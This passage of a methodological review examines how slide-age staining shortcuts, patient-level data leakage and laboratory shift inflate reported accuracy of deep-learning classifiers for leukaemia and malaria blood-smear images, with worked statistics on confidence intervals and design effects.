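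- **Colour alone.** Seven sharp APL images and seven blurred copies have the old tint. Among the recent tints there are 15 sharp APL images, 60 sharp images of other AML and 75 blurred copies. The best rule gets 82 of the 164 images right, or 50%.
- **Sharpness alone.** A rule that calls every sharp image "other AML" gets all 82 blurred copies and 60 sharp images right, or 87%.
- **Colour and sharpness.** A rule that also labels sharp images with the old tint as APL gets 7 more right, for a total of 91%.

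The old tint therefore adds 7 correct answers among the 82 sharp images, just as it would if there were no blurred class. The same holds for the quantity that training actually reduces, assuming the usual cross-entropy loss. For a sharp APL image, the loss is −log *p*(APL), where *p*(APL) is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It splits into two parts:

−log *p*(APL) = −log *p*(sharp) − log *p*(APL | sharp)

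The first part depends only on how well the network tells sharp images from blurred ones. The second is the loss on the original task of telling APL from other AML, which the network can still reduce by using colour. Adding the blurred class doesn't change which solution to the original task is best.

Sidhom and colleagues compare their method to image augmentation, in which developers alter training images so that a network learns to ignore the alteration. Colour augmentation, however, keeps the APL label on a recoloured APL image, so a network that relies on tint makes errors in training. Their method gives a blurred APL image a new label, and a network that relies on tint is not penalised on the sharp images.

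The blurred class may still have helped. Networks do not always find the best solution, and the filters that detect blur respond to fine detail, so the network may also have used them for chromatin. But one crisp cell border is enough to show that an image is sharp, so the network may not have needed to use chromatin. The only way to find out is to train the model with and without the blurred class and compare the results. The paper's main text reports no such comparison, and refers to the supplementary figures only for details of the patients and the effect of the number of cells. A simpler check would have been to report the AUC for the patients from 2018 alone, since a tint from before 2018 cannot help the model with them.

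### Results in the later patients

The single-cell model had an AUC of 0.890 in the discovery group but only 0.743 in the later patients. Sidhom and colleagues do not specify in the text whether these values describe single cells or whole patients, but they probably describe patients. The later group had twelve patients with each diagnosis, which makes 144 pairs, so without ties a patient-level AUC must be a multiple of 1/144, and 107/144 rounds to 0.743. This evidence is modest, because about one in seven three-digit values would fit by coincidence. For single immature cells, the team reports different values, 0.822 and 0.739, and no multiple of 1/144 rounds to 0.739.

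With so few patients, the AUC is very uncertain. Each patient takes part in 12 of the 144 pairs, so a single patient's score can move the AUC by up to 0.08. The Hanley-McNeil formula, a standard approximation, gives the squared standard error of an AUC of *A* as

[*A*(1 − *A*) + (*m* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / *mn*

where *m* and *n* are the numbers of patients with and without the disease, *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*). If the values do describe patients, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.54 to 0.94 for the later group and 0.80 to 0.98 for the discovery group. The interval for the difference between them runs from a rise of 0.07 to a fall of 0.37, so the whole fall could be due to chance.

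The shortcut could also explain part of the fall. Suppose that reading cells alone gives the model an AUC of 0.743 in both groups, and that in the discovery group the model also ranks the 7 old cases above everyone without APL. Its AUC there would be 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.743, or about 0.82, which accounts for a little over half of the fall. With 11 old cases it would be 0.87, which accounts for most of it. A change in staining or in the camera after 2018 could also have lowered the later score, which would be domain shift rather than a shortcut. The published results are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

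Splitting the patients by date made the later result more trustworthy than the earlier one. Every slide in the validation group is recent, so the tint of slides from before 2018 cannot help the network tell the two diagnoses apart. The shortcut could still lower the APL score of every recent slide by the same amount. That would leave the AUC unchanged, but a hospital that had chosen its threshold from the discovery group would miss more APL patients. To detect this, the team would have had to fix a threshold in advance and report the sensitivity in the later patients.

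The multiple-instance model did better. A conference abstract on the same patients, *Deep Learning for Distinguishing Morphological Features of Acute Promyelocytic Leukemia* (Sidhom, Siddarthan and colleagues, 2020), gives it an AUC of 0.861 in the later group, meaning it ranked 124 of the 144 pairs correctly. By the same formula, the 95% interval runs from about 0.71 to 1. The model ranked 17 more pairs correctly than the single-cell model, a difference that two patients could account for. The share of promyelocytes reported by the CellaVision software, which a hospital could use without a new model, had an AUC of 0.611. The abstract doesn't mention slide age or the blurred class.

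In the later patients, the models did better at the patient level with all cell types than with immature cells alone. Slide age is a poor explanation for this because all the later slides are recent, although in the discovery group a tint across the whole slide would produce the same pattern by affecting every cell. Other cell types may also differ in APL, as the team suggests for platelets, or the average may be steadier with more cells. The model performed particularly badly on smears with few cells.

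The team also reported a previously undescribed sign of APL. In immature cells from APL patients, the network relied mostly on the nucleus, where the chromatin looked condensed and central, whereas in other AML it relied more on the cytoplasm. These cells came from the later patients, but the network had been trained on the discovery slides, in which the date was linked to the diagnosis and might have affected how the nuclei looked. The finding needs confirmation on slides from the same period, ideally by readers who do not know the diagnosis.

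### The comparison with ten clinicians

Ten leukaemia doctors and blood pathologists diagnosed the 24 later patients from the same cell images. The multiple-instance model matched or outperformed nine of them. None of the slides was old, so the comparison is largely free of the slide-age shortcut.

The comparison between the model and the clinicians is weaker than it sounds. Each clinician gave one answer per patient, which produced one sensitivity and one false-alarm rate. The team compared these with the model's whole curve, which shows its sensitivity at every false-alarm rate. The comparison therefore used the point on the curve most relevant to each clinician, whereas a hospital would have to choose a single threshold beforehand. There were also only 12 APL patients, so one extra correct diagnosis raises sensitivity by about 8 percentage points.

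The clinicians also had to work from the images alone. At the bedside they would know whether the patient was bleeding and have the blood counts and clotting tests. The study did not test whether doctors diagnose APL better with the model than without it. Sidhom and colleagues list that as future work, along with tests on images from other hospitals.

### Later models and reuse of the slides

The team made its images public, and the public set still contained the link between date and diagnosis. In *Detection of acute promyelocytic leukemia in peripheral blood and bone marrow*, Manescu, Narayanan and colleagues (2023) trained a multiple-instance model called MILLIE on images from 33 of the APL patients and all 72 patients with other AML. They split the patients at random into three parts and tested on each part in turn. They reported an AUC of 0.96 and presented it as an improvement on the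 original 0.86.

The two figures are not comparable, because the original one came only from later patients. A random split puts old slides in both the training and the test sets, and it mixes periods with very different shares of APL. On the estimates in the table, APL patients account for all the slides from before 2018, a fifth of those from 2018, and half of those from 2019 and 2020. Adding the later patients makes the date more informative, even though their own slides are balanced. A model that recognised only the period would have an AUC of about 0.71 on the combined patients, compared with 0.66 in the discovery group.

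During training, Manescu and colleagues randomly changed the hue and brightness of the images, which gave MILLIE some protection by making tint a less reliable clue. They did this to compensate for differences between cameras and microscopes, and they do not mention slide age or test for it. A separate experiment gives better evidence that their method can recognise cells. They trained another MILLIE model on other public images, and it reached an AUC of 0.88 on 611 promyelocytes and 3,000 other cells from a collection not used in its training. This is encouraging, but it does not show how much of the 0.96 came from the date.

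Two other studies reused the Johns Hopkins slides. *Pixel-Level Explanation of Multiple Instance Learning Models in Biomedical Single Cell Images* (2023) used the data from all 106 patients, which it called DeepAPL, to compare methods of marking the pixels that influence a model's output. A known shortcut could be very useful for this comparison, because a good method should reveal it, but the paper's description of the data gives only the hospital and the number of patients with each diagnosis. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026) pretrained a network on a large public collection of white cells and then adapted it to APL, keeping the original division into 82 earlier and 24 later patients. Its test is therefore as well protected against the old tint as the original study's, and has the same wide margin of error, but the old slides remain in the training data.

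Models built on other collections may have the same problem. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Identifies Abnormal Promyelocytes in Peripheral Blood Based on Morphological Analysis*, used smears from 422 patients admitted to one Chinese hospital between 2020 and 2025. All the smears were stained with the same brand of kit and scanned on the same model of scanner, which removes some sources of variation. But the team does not report how the dates compared between the 122 APL patients and the 300 others, and it did not test the model at a second hospital. The 300 others were healthy or had conditions such as pneumonia, anaemia and myelodysplastic syndrome. None had another type of acute leukaemia, so the task was easier than the one at Johns Hopkins.

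Wang and colleagues report a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.85 for abnormal promyelocytes, with an overall accuracy of 0.96. These figures are consistent only if about 92% of the test cells were abnormal, but the four pathologists' figures in the same table imply about 7 to 15%. The team may have swapped the two classes in the model's results. If so, the model correctly identified 85% of the abnormal cells and 97% of the others, and its sensitivity would still be well above the pathologists' roughly 50%.

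The team argues that its heatmaps, which highlight the granules and the outline of the nucleus, show that the model uses biology rather than spurious patterns. The stain gives both structures their colour, so the model could still be using a shortcut based on colour. The team also found that staining artefacts and blurred edges caused false alarms, and it acknowledges that the model may have overfitted to the hospital's staining.

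*Breaking Down the Hierarchy* (2025) used 84 slides from a hospital in the Middle East to distinguish seven classes, including APL, an average of 12 slides per class. The team split the data by slide, but that would not remove any link between diagnosis and slide date. *A Study of Age and Sex Bias in Multiple Instance Learning* (2023) examined patients' age and sex as confounders instead, in a Munich collection with 24 APL patients. Researchers could run a similar analysis on slide age if collections included the date of each smear.

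Another option is to limit the information given to the final classifier. *An End-to-End Pipeline for Early Diagnosis of Acute Promyelocytic Leukemia* first identifies promyelocytes and bases its initial assessment on them. Eckardt and colleagues did something similar with bone marrow, which is stained and photographed in much the same way as blood. They trained separate networks to recognise myeloblasts, promyelocytes and Auer rods, using haematologists' labels for individual cells. The final classifier received only the proportion of each in the smear, not the image, so it could not use the tint directly. Tint could still affect the result if, for example, darker granules led the promyelocyte network to count too many cells.

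In a study with 51 APL patients, Eckardt and colleagues' model distinguished APL from other AML with an AUC of 0.86 (95% interval 0.78 to 0.93) and from healthy donors with an AUC of 0.96. They do not report slide dates. The 0.96 is also harder to interpret because the donors all came from one centre and were about twenty years younger than the APL patients, who came from multicentre studies and a registry.

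## Cells from one slide in both training and test data

Sidhom and colleagues split their data by patient, but many studies of public blood-cell images divide the cells at random, so cells from one slide end up in both the training and the test data. This leakage can raise a model's test score even when no property of the slides, such as age, is linked to the diagnosis overall.

Cells on one slide look alike for reasons unrelated to disease. They come from the same tube of blood and share a film and a stain. *MalariaNet* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2026) lists staining batch, illumination, focus and background as shared features. The cells still vary, because the film thins towards one end and the operator may refocus between photographs, but they usually resemble each other more than they resemble cells from other slides.

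### What a network gains by recognising the slide

The best-studied example is the NIH malaria set, a public collection of 27,558 images of single red cells from the US National Institutes of Health. *Pre-trained convolutional neural networks as feature extractors toward improved malaria parasite detection* (Rajaraman, Antani and colleagues, 2018) describes how the team made it. They collected Giemsa-stained thin smears from 150 people infected with *Plasmodium falciparum* and 50 healthy people at a hospital in Chittagong, Bangladesh, and photographed the smears with a smartphone attached to a microscope. An expert in Bangkok marked the cells, and a program cut out each one. Half of the images show infected cells.

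The set has an average of 138 cells per person. If a developer randomly assigns 70% of the cells to training and 15% to testing, an average slide supplies about 97 training cells and 21 test cells. Nearly every test cell then has dozens of cells from its own slide in the training set.

Recognising the slide helps a model because it reveals part of the label. The slides of the 50 healthy people contain only uninfected cells, but many uninfected cells also come from infected people's slides, according to the National Library of Medicine, the NIH branch that hosts the set. If each person supplied the same number of uninfected cells, a model that recognised every slide and ignored the cells would be right for about 62% of the images, compared with 50% for guessing.

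It also lets the model learn how that particular slide took up the stain. The uninfected images include cells with stain deposits, and a faint violet dot that would be a parasite on a pale slide may be a deposit on a dark one. A network trained on both slides can learn a separate colour rule for each and apply it to the test cells, but it has no such rule for a new patient's slide. These slide-specific rules probably account for most of the gain in the malaria set, though nobody seems to have measured the two effects separately.

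### The first comparison, in 2018

Rajaraman's team measured the effect when they published the set. They used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and, for each part, trains a network on the other four and tests it on that one. They did this once with each patient's cells kept in the same part and once with cells divided without regard to patient. When the parts shared patients, their best model, which used the ResNet-50 network, misclassified 1.4% of all cells and missed 1.9% of infected ones. When patients were kept separate, those rates rose to 4.1% and 5.3%.

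The team blamed differences in staining between patients. They suggested training on more varied stains or correcting the colours.

This comparison is good evidence that mixing patients inflated the score. Five-fold cross-validation tests every cell once under either split, so the drop in score cannot come from happening to test on difficult slides. However, the comparison covers only one model and slides from one hospital.

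*Malaria Screener* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2020), which describes a smartphone app based on this work, repeats both figures. Its label for the 95.9%, "patient-level", is easy to misread, because the figure is the share of cells that the model classified correctly in new patients. For thick smears, in which the blood forms a deeper layer, the paper also reports a patient-level accuracy of 78%. This appears to be the share of patients classified correctly, since the reported sensitivity and specificity correspond exactly to 119 of 150 infected people and 37 of 50 healthy ones. A model can therefore classify nearly all cells correctly and still misdiagnose many people.

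Separating the patients is easy, because the file names identify them and the National Library of Medicine's *Malaria Data* page links to lists that match cells to patients. But the page also links to copies of the dataset on other sites. The TensorFlow copy has all 27,558 images in one group and labels each image, but it has no field for the patient. Anyone who splits that copy at random will put cells from the same patient in both training and test data, without any warning.

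### The MalariaNet re-test

According to Hou and colleagues, nearly all later work on the malaria set, including the first version of their own study, split it by cell. They had designed MalariaNet, a network with 21,000 adjustable numbers, to run on a cheap microcontroller. In 2026 they retrained it and seven other networks under two splits. One divided the cells at random, and the other was slide-disjoint, keeping all cells from a slide in the same set, with about 140 slides for training, 30 for validation and 30 for testing. They ran each experiment three times, each with a different seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices.

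| Network | Accuracy, split by cell (%) | Accuracy, split by slide (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 96.15 | 95.90 | 0.25 |
| MobileNetV2 | 96.90 | 96.51 | 0.39 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 97.22 | 96.75 | 0.47 |
| Tiny-MobileNetV2 | 96.69 | 95.83 | 0.86 |
| SingleStream | 96.28 | 95.37 | 0.91 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 97.58 | 96.56 | 1.02 |
| MobileNetV3-Small | 97.37 | 96.13 | 1.24 |
| MalariaNet | 97.06 | 95.61 | 1.45 |

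All eight networks did worse on new slides, by an average of 0.8 points. The three with the smallest drops had been pretrained on ordinary photographs. When the team retrained these three from random weights, the drop grew to 0.75 points for ResNet-18 and 0.97 for MobileNetV2, but only to 0.56 for EfficientNet-B0. Pretraining may therefore reduce the drop, though not for every network.

Hou and colleagues describe MalariaNet's fall of 1.45 points as within the noise between seeds, but it is larger than the standard deviation they report for the slide-disjoint runs, 1.02 points. Even so, three runs are too few to establish a fall of this size. MalariaNet scored 96.7, 96.0 and 94.2% in its three slide-disjoint runs, and a standard 95% interval for the change extends from a drop of about 4 points to a rise of about 1.

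Instead, the team relies on the fall in all eight networks' scores. If the results were independent and each was as likely to rise as to fall, the chance of eight falls would be 1 in 256. But the networks were all tested on the same slides. Each seed also determines which slides go into the test set, so three draws of difficult slides could have lowered all eight scores. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the results are not independent and give no probability.

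The two comparisons nevertheless support each other. For new patients, the 2018 model scored 95.9%, and the eight networks in 2026 scored between 95.4% and 96.8%. The main difference is that scores for mixed patients were lower in 2026, possibly because Hou and colleagues randomly varied the colours of the training images, which makes a slide harder to recognise by its tint.

Hou and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured this leakage on the malaria set before, but they overlooked the 2018 comparison. Their table of earlier results includes a 2018 accuracy of 95.9%, which they describe as a by-cell score. Rajaraman's score for separate patients is also 95.9%, so they may have misread that result.

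### Design improvements that disappeared

The MalariaNet study's new contribution is evidence that leakage can affect which design looks best. MalariaNet has one branch for stain colour, another for shapes of different sizes and a gate that combines the two. To test whether each part helped, the team removed or simplified it and retrained the network. With cells split at random, the full design beat the simpler versions by 0.37 to 0.78 points. On new slides, the differences ranged from a gain of 0.24 points to a loss of 0.08, all much smaller than the variation between seeds. Removing the colour branch made no measurable difference.

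The ranking of the networks changed too. When the training and test data shared patients, MalariaNet slightly outperformed MobileNetV2, which is about a hundred times larger. On new slides, MalariaNet was 0.9 points behind.

In a variant called MalariaNet-P, the final classifier compares each cell's features with a learned prototype for "infected" and another for "uninfected". The team trained this variant and the original on the NIH cells and tested them on slides from another laboratory with a different malaria species. When the training set came from a random split by cell, the variant scored 70.8% and the original 63.8%. An earlier version of the study presented this 7.0-point gain as a real improvement. When the training set came from the slide-disjoint split, the scores were 55.0% and 53.2%, a gain of 1.8 points with a standard deviation of over 5 points between seeds. For one seed,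 the variant did worse than the original.

Hou and colleagues conclude that leakage created the apparent improvement. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows, because the outside slides never appeared in training under either split. The random split draws training cells from all 200 people, while the slide-disjoint split draws them from only about 140, so its networks trained on fewer stains. The splits also use different validation cells to determine when training stops. Either difference could affect performance on outside slides. Labeling every outside cell uninfected would have scored 55%, so both models in the last comparison had largely failed. The experiment does show that the design did not reliably produce the 7-point gain.

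### How much information a slide contains

Splitting by slide removes the upward bias in the score, but a test on thousands of cells from a few slides is still less precise than it looks, because cells from the same slide provide partly overlapping information.

Suppose each of *k* slides supplies *m* cells, and each cell counts as 1 if the model classifies it correctly and 0 if not. Let *σ*² be the variance of a single cell's result, and *ρ* the correlation between the results of two cells from the same slide. If *ρ* is 0, cells on one slide are no more alike than any others. If it is 1, the model gets all the cells on a slide right or all of them wrong. The total for one slide has variance *mσ*² + *m*(*m* − 1)*ρσ*², so the variance of the accuracy over all *km* cells is

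(*σ*² / *km*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of cells by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent cells that would give an equally precise result.

In the malaria set, *m* is about 138. If *ρ* is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 137 × 0.1, or 14.7, and the 27,558 cells give as much information about accuracy as about 1,880 independent ones. For an accuracy of 95.9%, the 95% margin of error would grow from 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points. Doubling the number of cells per slide would raise the effective sample size only to about 1,930, while doubling the number of slides would double it.

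The value of 0.1 is an illustration, but it is consistent with measurements. Hou and colleagues estimated the design effect by repeatedly drawing whole slides at random from the test set and recalculating the accuracy. It ranged from 4 to 27 across their three test sets, each of which had 30 slides and between 3,320 and 4,719 cells. By the formula, this range corresponds to a *ρ* of roughly 0.03 to 0.17. With a design effect of 27, 4,719 test cells estimate accuracy about as precisely as 175 independent ones. These values are rough because the formula assumes that every slide has the same number of cells, whereas the largest slide in the collection has 2.5% of all the cells, five times the average.

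The same problem affects statistical guarantees about a device's errors. *PathoSafe* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, adds a step that lets MalariaNet refer doubtful cells to a specialist, and calculates an upper limit for the remaining error on degraded images. Treating the cells as independent gave a limit of 0.054, but this held in only 20% of the slide-disjoint splits used to check it. Treating the slide as the unit gave a valid but much looser limit of about 0.27. The team had about 30 slides and estimates that a useful guarantee would take about 38 independent ones, though that estimate depends on its assumptions.

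*Performance evaluation of deep neural ensembles toward malaria parasite detection* (Rajaraman, Jaeger and Antani, 2019) contradicts both comparisons. It reports 99.5% accuracy on the malaria set with no patient in both the training and test data, though the design effect raises a question about this result too. Rajaraman and colleagues averaged the outputs of two networks and retrained the networks fully, instead of only using them to extract features as in 2018. Better training could explain part of the improvement, but the three pretrained networks in the MalariaNet study reached only 95.9 to 96.8% on new slides.

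The 99.5% also varied little, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points across the five folds. Each fold had about 5,500 cells, and if those cells were independent, chance alone would produce a spread of about 0.1 points. A design effect of 4 would raise that to 0.2 points, and one of 14.7 would raise it to almost 0.4. The networks may have performed equally well on every patient's stain, or the folds may not have kept patients separate as intended.

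Wrong labels make the high score harder to explain. A relabelled version of the dataset on IEEE DataPort was created because, according to its description, a relatively large proportion of the images had the wrong label. To agree with 99.5% of the original labels, a network would have to reproduce most of those mistakes in patients it had never seen. Repeating the experiment, using the public list of patients to keep each patient's cells in either the training or the test data, would show whether the network scores as high on new patients.

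### C-NMC: leukaemia cells with known patients

Leakage can be a bigger problem in leukaemia sets, because one person's cells often all have the same label. C-NMC 2019 is a public set of single-cell images for detecting acute lymphoblastic leukaemia (ALL), a cancer of immature lymphoid cells. *Hybrid deep layered network model based on multi-scale feature extraction* reports 10,661 training images from 73 people (47 with leukaemia and 26 without), 1,867 preliminary test images from 28 others, and 2,586 final test images from 17 people. The two training groups add up to 73, so nobody in the training set supplied both kinds of cell. Identifying the person a cell came from is therefore enough to determine its label, whereas in the malaria set it would only partly determine the label.

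The organisers of C-NMC divided the training images into three groups, with no person in more than one. Albzour (2026) confirmed this in *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models*, and also confirmed that none of the 28 people in the preliminary test set appears in the training set. Developers can therefore split the data by patient. The labels for the final test set are not public.

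Some studies ignore which slide or patient each cell came from when they split their images. Abd El-Ghany, Elmogy and Abd El-Aziz (2023), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis System for Blood Diseases Using EfficientNet-B3*, divided the 10,661 training images into 9,594 for training, 533 for validation and 534 for testing, and reported an accuracy of 98.3%. They do not mention keeping each patient's images in one set, and the sizes are almost exactly 90, 5 and 5% of the total, which would be unlikely if they had split the images by patient. *Hybrid deep layered network model based on multi-scale feature extraction* describes a 70, 15 and 15% split of the same images, and its sizes also match the percentages almost exactly.

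Abd El-Ghany and colleagues also describe retraining the model whenever its test error was not low. This is a second form of leakage, because the team then chooses which version of the model to keep partly by its results on the test images.

Scores are lower when models are tested on new people. Albzour trained five models on the 73 people and tested them on the 28 others. The best, EfficientNet-B0, had an AUC of 0.88, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.67, so it labelled about a third of the normal cells as leukaemic. Its accuracy was about 82%, calculated from these figures. Albzour reports that entries in the original competition reached F1 scores, which combine precision and sensitivity, from the high eighties to the low nineties on the final test set.

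The gap between 98 and 82% cannot all be due to leakage, because the two studies used different networks, training methods and test images. Albzour isolated the effect of leakage using two simple classifiers that used features from a pretrained network. Their AUC was about 0.04 higher when cells from the same person could be in both the training and the test data. Albzour considers this a conservative estimate because the pretrained network stayed fixed, which limits how much the models could memorise about individual people. A network that adjusts all its weights during training might gain more from this overlap, but the comparison did not include one.

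The preliminary test set that Albzour calls external comes from the same collection as the training images, so the test shows how the models handle new people but does not validate them in another laboratory. With only 28 people, the result is also less certain than the reported AUC variation of 0.016 suggests, because that figure covers only repeated training runs.

### ALL-IDB: leukaemia cells with unknown patients

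Nobody can check for this kind of leakage in ALL-IDB, a small leukaemia dataset from the University of Milan. For *Tens of images can suffice to train neural networks*, Schouten, Matek and colleagues (2021) obtained 260 single-cell images, half from people with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia and half from healthy people. The images came from 108 larger photographs, some of which overlapped. The team asked how many people had supplied the cells and which cells came from whom, but this information was not available, so they could not split the data by patient.

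The original labels came from the patient's diagnosis, so in this set too, recognising the slide would be enough to determine the label. Schouten and colleagues also found ten duplicate images and removed them. If these had stayed in and formed ten separate pairs, a random tenfold split would have tested about 18 of the 260 images on a model trained on their copies. The model could have classified those images from memory alone.

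The team's network reached an AUC of 0.97. Part of the task was easy. An expert relabelled the 250 remaining images and found that 28 of the non-blast images showed platelets and 22 showed neutrophils with segmented nuclei, both of which look very different from lymphoblasts. The AUC already exceeded 0.9 with about 30 training images. Yet in networks trained on 10 or 50 images, maps of the influential pixels mainly highlighted the area around the cell. The early success may have depended partly on the background, although such maps are only indirect evidence.

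Schouten and colleagues defend their random split by citing earlier work that found no significant correlation between cells from the same patient's smear. That work used a different set of images, which showed blasts in acute myeloid leukaemia. Experts had labelled those cells by type, so recognising the slide would reveal little about the label. The finding may well be right for that set but not apply to ALL-IDB.

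Other public leukaemia sets also do not show which images came from the same patient. *Automated leukemia detection from microscopic images using deep transfer learning* used 10,700 images without patient identifiers, and its authors acknowledge that they cannot confirm whether several images came from one person. *Evidential Uncertainty in Blood-Smear Image Classification* used 3,562 images from 89 people, also without a list matching images to people. The team trained its model with five seeds but kept the same random split each time, and notes that repeating the training this way does not reduce the risk of leakage. Only the people who hold the original records can supply the missing identities. Developers would then have to split the images by patient and retrain their models.

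## New stains, new scanners and debris the model has never seen

Splitting images by patient tests a model on new people, but their slides still come from the laboratory that supplied the training data. Other hospitals will use different stains and microscopes, and their slides will contain debris unlike anything in the training set.

### Why a classifier always gives an answer

A classifier has a fixed list of classes, which usually does not include "none of these". Its last layer produces one number for each class, *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

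*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / [exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + …]

The probabilities a malaria model assigns to "infected" and "uninfected" always add up to 1. If the model receives a picture of a dust particle, it still divides the probability between those two labels, and the software reports whichever is more probable.

That probability can be high even when the image resembles nothing in the training set. With two classes, it depends only on the difference between the two numbers. In MalariaNet, the small network that Hou and colleagues designed for a microcontroller, this difference is a weighted sum of 64 features plus a constant. The weights define a boundary between infected and uninfected training cells, and the probability depends on how far an image lies from that boundary, not on whether it resembles any training cell. For example, a difference of 2 in favour of "infected" gives a probability of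 88%. If a darker stain doubled every feature of the same cell, the difference would rise to about 4 (ignoring the constant) and the probability to 98%.

Some unfamiliar images fall near the model's decision boundary, so low confidence is still a useful warning. He and colleagues tested this on images of NIH cells from new slides, which they degraded with colour casts, noise, blur and lower resolution. In three runs, MalariaNet classified 83, 83 and 61% of these cells correctly. Among the half it classified most confidently, accuracy rose to 95, 93 and 71%, which still left 29% of those answers wrong in the worst run.

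### MalariaNet in two other laboratories

Hou and colleagues also tested MalariaNet on two outside collections without retraining it. The first, MP-IDB, contains the same species as the NIH training cells, *Plasmodium falciparum*, but a European laboratory stained and photographed the smears. The team cut 1,185 infected and 2,000 uninfected cells from 104 MP-IDB images. The second, BBBC041 from the Broad Institute, has a different species, *Plasmodium vivax*, as well as a different stain and scanner. The team used 2,452 infected and 3,000 uninfected cells from it.

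The table gives averages over three training runs on the slide-disjoint split, with the standard deviation between runs for the outside collections.

| Test cells | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, new slides | 93.9 | 97.4 | 0.988 |
| MP-IDB | 74.0 ± 8.3 | 82.7 ± 5.8 | 0.865 |
| BBBC041 | 96.4 ± 4.2 | 18.0 ± 12.8 | 0.768 |

On BBBC041, the model called most healthy red cells infected. Its sensitivity of 96% is therefore unimpressive, since calling every cell infected would give 100%. A version trained on the random split by cell had a specificity of 37.2%, with a 95% interval of 35.5 to 38.9%. That interval reflects only chance in which cells were sampled, and the table shows far larger variation between training runs.

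The team attributes the sharp drop in specificity to the change of species, because the model did much better on MP-IDB. This is doubtful, because specificity is measured only on uninfected cells, which contain no parasites. The species could matter indirectly, for example if the red cells of people with *P. vivax* differ in other ways. But the stain, the scanner and the way the team cut out the cells are more direct explanations. Comparing the two collections cannot show which explanation is right, because they differ in laboratory as well as species.

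Part of the failure came from a threshold that was too low. The model still tended to score infected cells higher than uninfected ones, with an AUC of 0.768, but most cells of both kinds scored above the threshold. Raising it would reduce false alarms but cause the model to miss more infected cells, and a laboratory would need its own labelled cells to choose the new value. No threshold could restore the model's accuracy on NIH slides.

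On BBBC041, removing the stain-colour branch from the model trained on the random split raised specificity from 37.2 to 62.3% and accuracy from 63.8 to 74.0%, but lowered sensitivity from 96.3 to 88.4%. The branch uses fixed colour weights chosen for Giemsa stain, and Hou and colleagues suggest these may fit the NIH colours too closely. They draw no conclusion about the design, however, because the networks had trained on the random split, and MalariaNet-P's gain on the same collection had mostly disappeared without that split.

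On MP-IDB, the fall was smaller but still large, and some of it may come from how the team cropped the cells. The NIH set supplies single-cell images, but for MP-IDB the team used expert markings to find infected cells and its own software to find uninfected ones. The team argues that bad cropping would mainly have lowered specificity, which stayed higher than sensitivity. This argument is inconclusive because, although sensitivity fell by more percentage points, the false-alarm rate rose almost sevenfold (from 2.6 to 17.3%), while the rate of missed infections rose about fourfold. The team also excluded uninfected cells that overlapped a parasite or a white cell, which a device in use would have to handle.

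Networks that were accurate on NIH cells could still do badly on images from another laboratory. Three small networks, including MalariaNet, scored between 96.3 and 97.1% on the random NIH split, but 48.4, 59.7 and 63.8% on BBBC041. Eight networks that had scored within 1.4 points of each other on new slides ranged from 62.4 to 77.1% under the heaviest simulated colour casts, noise, blur and loss of resolution. MalariaNet had the second-smallest drop under this simulated damage, yet its specificity was only 18% on the real change of laboratory in BBBC041.

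### What the error rates mean for a patient

A positive result is less likely to be correct when few of the people tested are infected. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have malaria, a prevalence of 10%. With the MP-IDB error rates, a test would flag 74 of the 100 infected people and 156 of the 900 others, so only 32% of its positive results would be correct. Hou and colleagues give this figure, compared with 80% for the error rates on new NIH slides. The same calculation for BBBC041 gives about 12%, so a positive result would barely raise a person's chance of having malaria above 10%.

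These percentages apply the error rates for single cells to people. They would hold for cells if 10% of a patient's red cells were infected, which is an exceptionally heavy infection. If 1% were infected, only about 4% of the cells flagged on MP-IDB slides would contain a parasite.

Diagnosing a person requires combining results from many cells, which MalariaNet does not do. Suppose a device examines 1,000 red cells per person and counts the ones it flags as infected. At MalariaNet's measured speed of 0.8 seconds per cell, this would take about 14 minutes. With the NIH error rates, a healthy person would have about 26 flagged cells, with a standard deviation of 5, and someone with 1% of their red cells infected would have about 35. Counts for healthy and infected people would overlap, but a person's count would still give some information about whether they are infected.

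With the MP-IDB error rates, the healthy person would have about 173 flagged cells, with a standard deviation of 12, and the infected person about 179. The difference is now only half a standard deviation, so the count is almost useless for diagnosing this infection. This calculation is also optimistic, because it treats the errors as independent, and cells on the same slide tend to be misclassified together. Using the scores instead of yes-or-no calls could help somewhat. Still, Hou and colleagues' description of the MP-IDB results as "usable" applies better to sorting single cells than to diagnosing people.

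### Outside tests with a different task

A model's score on outside data can be compared with its original score only if the task is the same. Loddo, Fadda and Di Ruberto (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Convolutional Networks for Malaria Diagnosis*, trained eleven networks to distinguish healthy from infected cells in the NIH dataset. The best classified 97.7% of the test cells correctly. The networks transferred poorly to parasites from MP-IDB.

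That outside test contained no healthy cells. The task was to separate parasites in the ring stage, an early stage of growth, from parasites in later stages. The NIH networks had learned only to separate rings from healthy cells. Even a perfect detector of infection would fail this test, because it would label every cell infected. Differences in staining may have contributed to the poor result, but the change of task would have been enough to produce it. Accuracy would also be hard to interpret, because 1,230 of the 1,297 parasites were rings, so a program that labelled every parasite a ring would be 95% accurate.

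Testing on an outside collection can also make a model look better than it is. In *Automated bone marrow cell classification using ensemble learning*, Mehmood, Zubair and colleagues (2026) combined two networks to sort bone-marrow cells into 21 classes. Bone marrow contains many more immature cells than blood does. The model had an F1 score of 0.96 on images from the Munich collection it had trained on, and 1.00 on an outside collection assembled by Bodzas.

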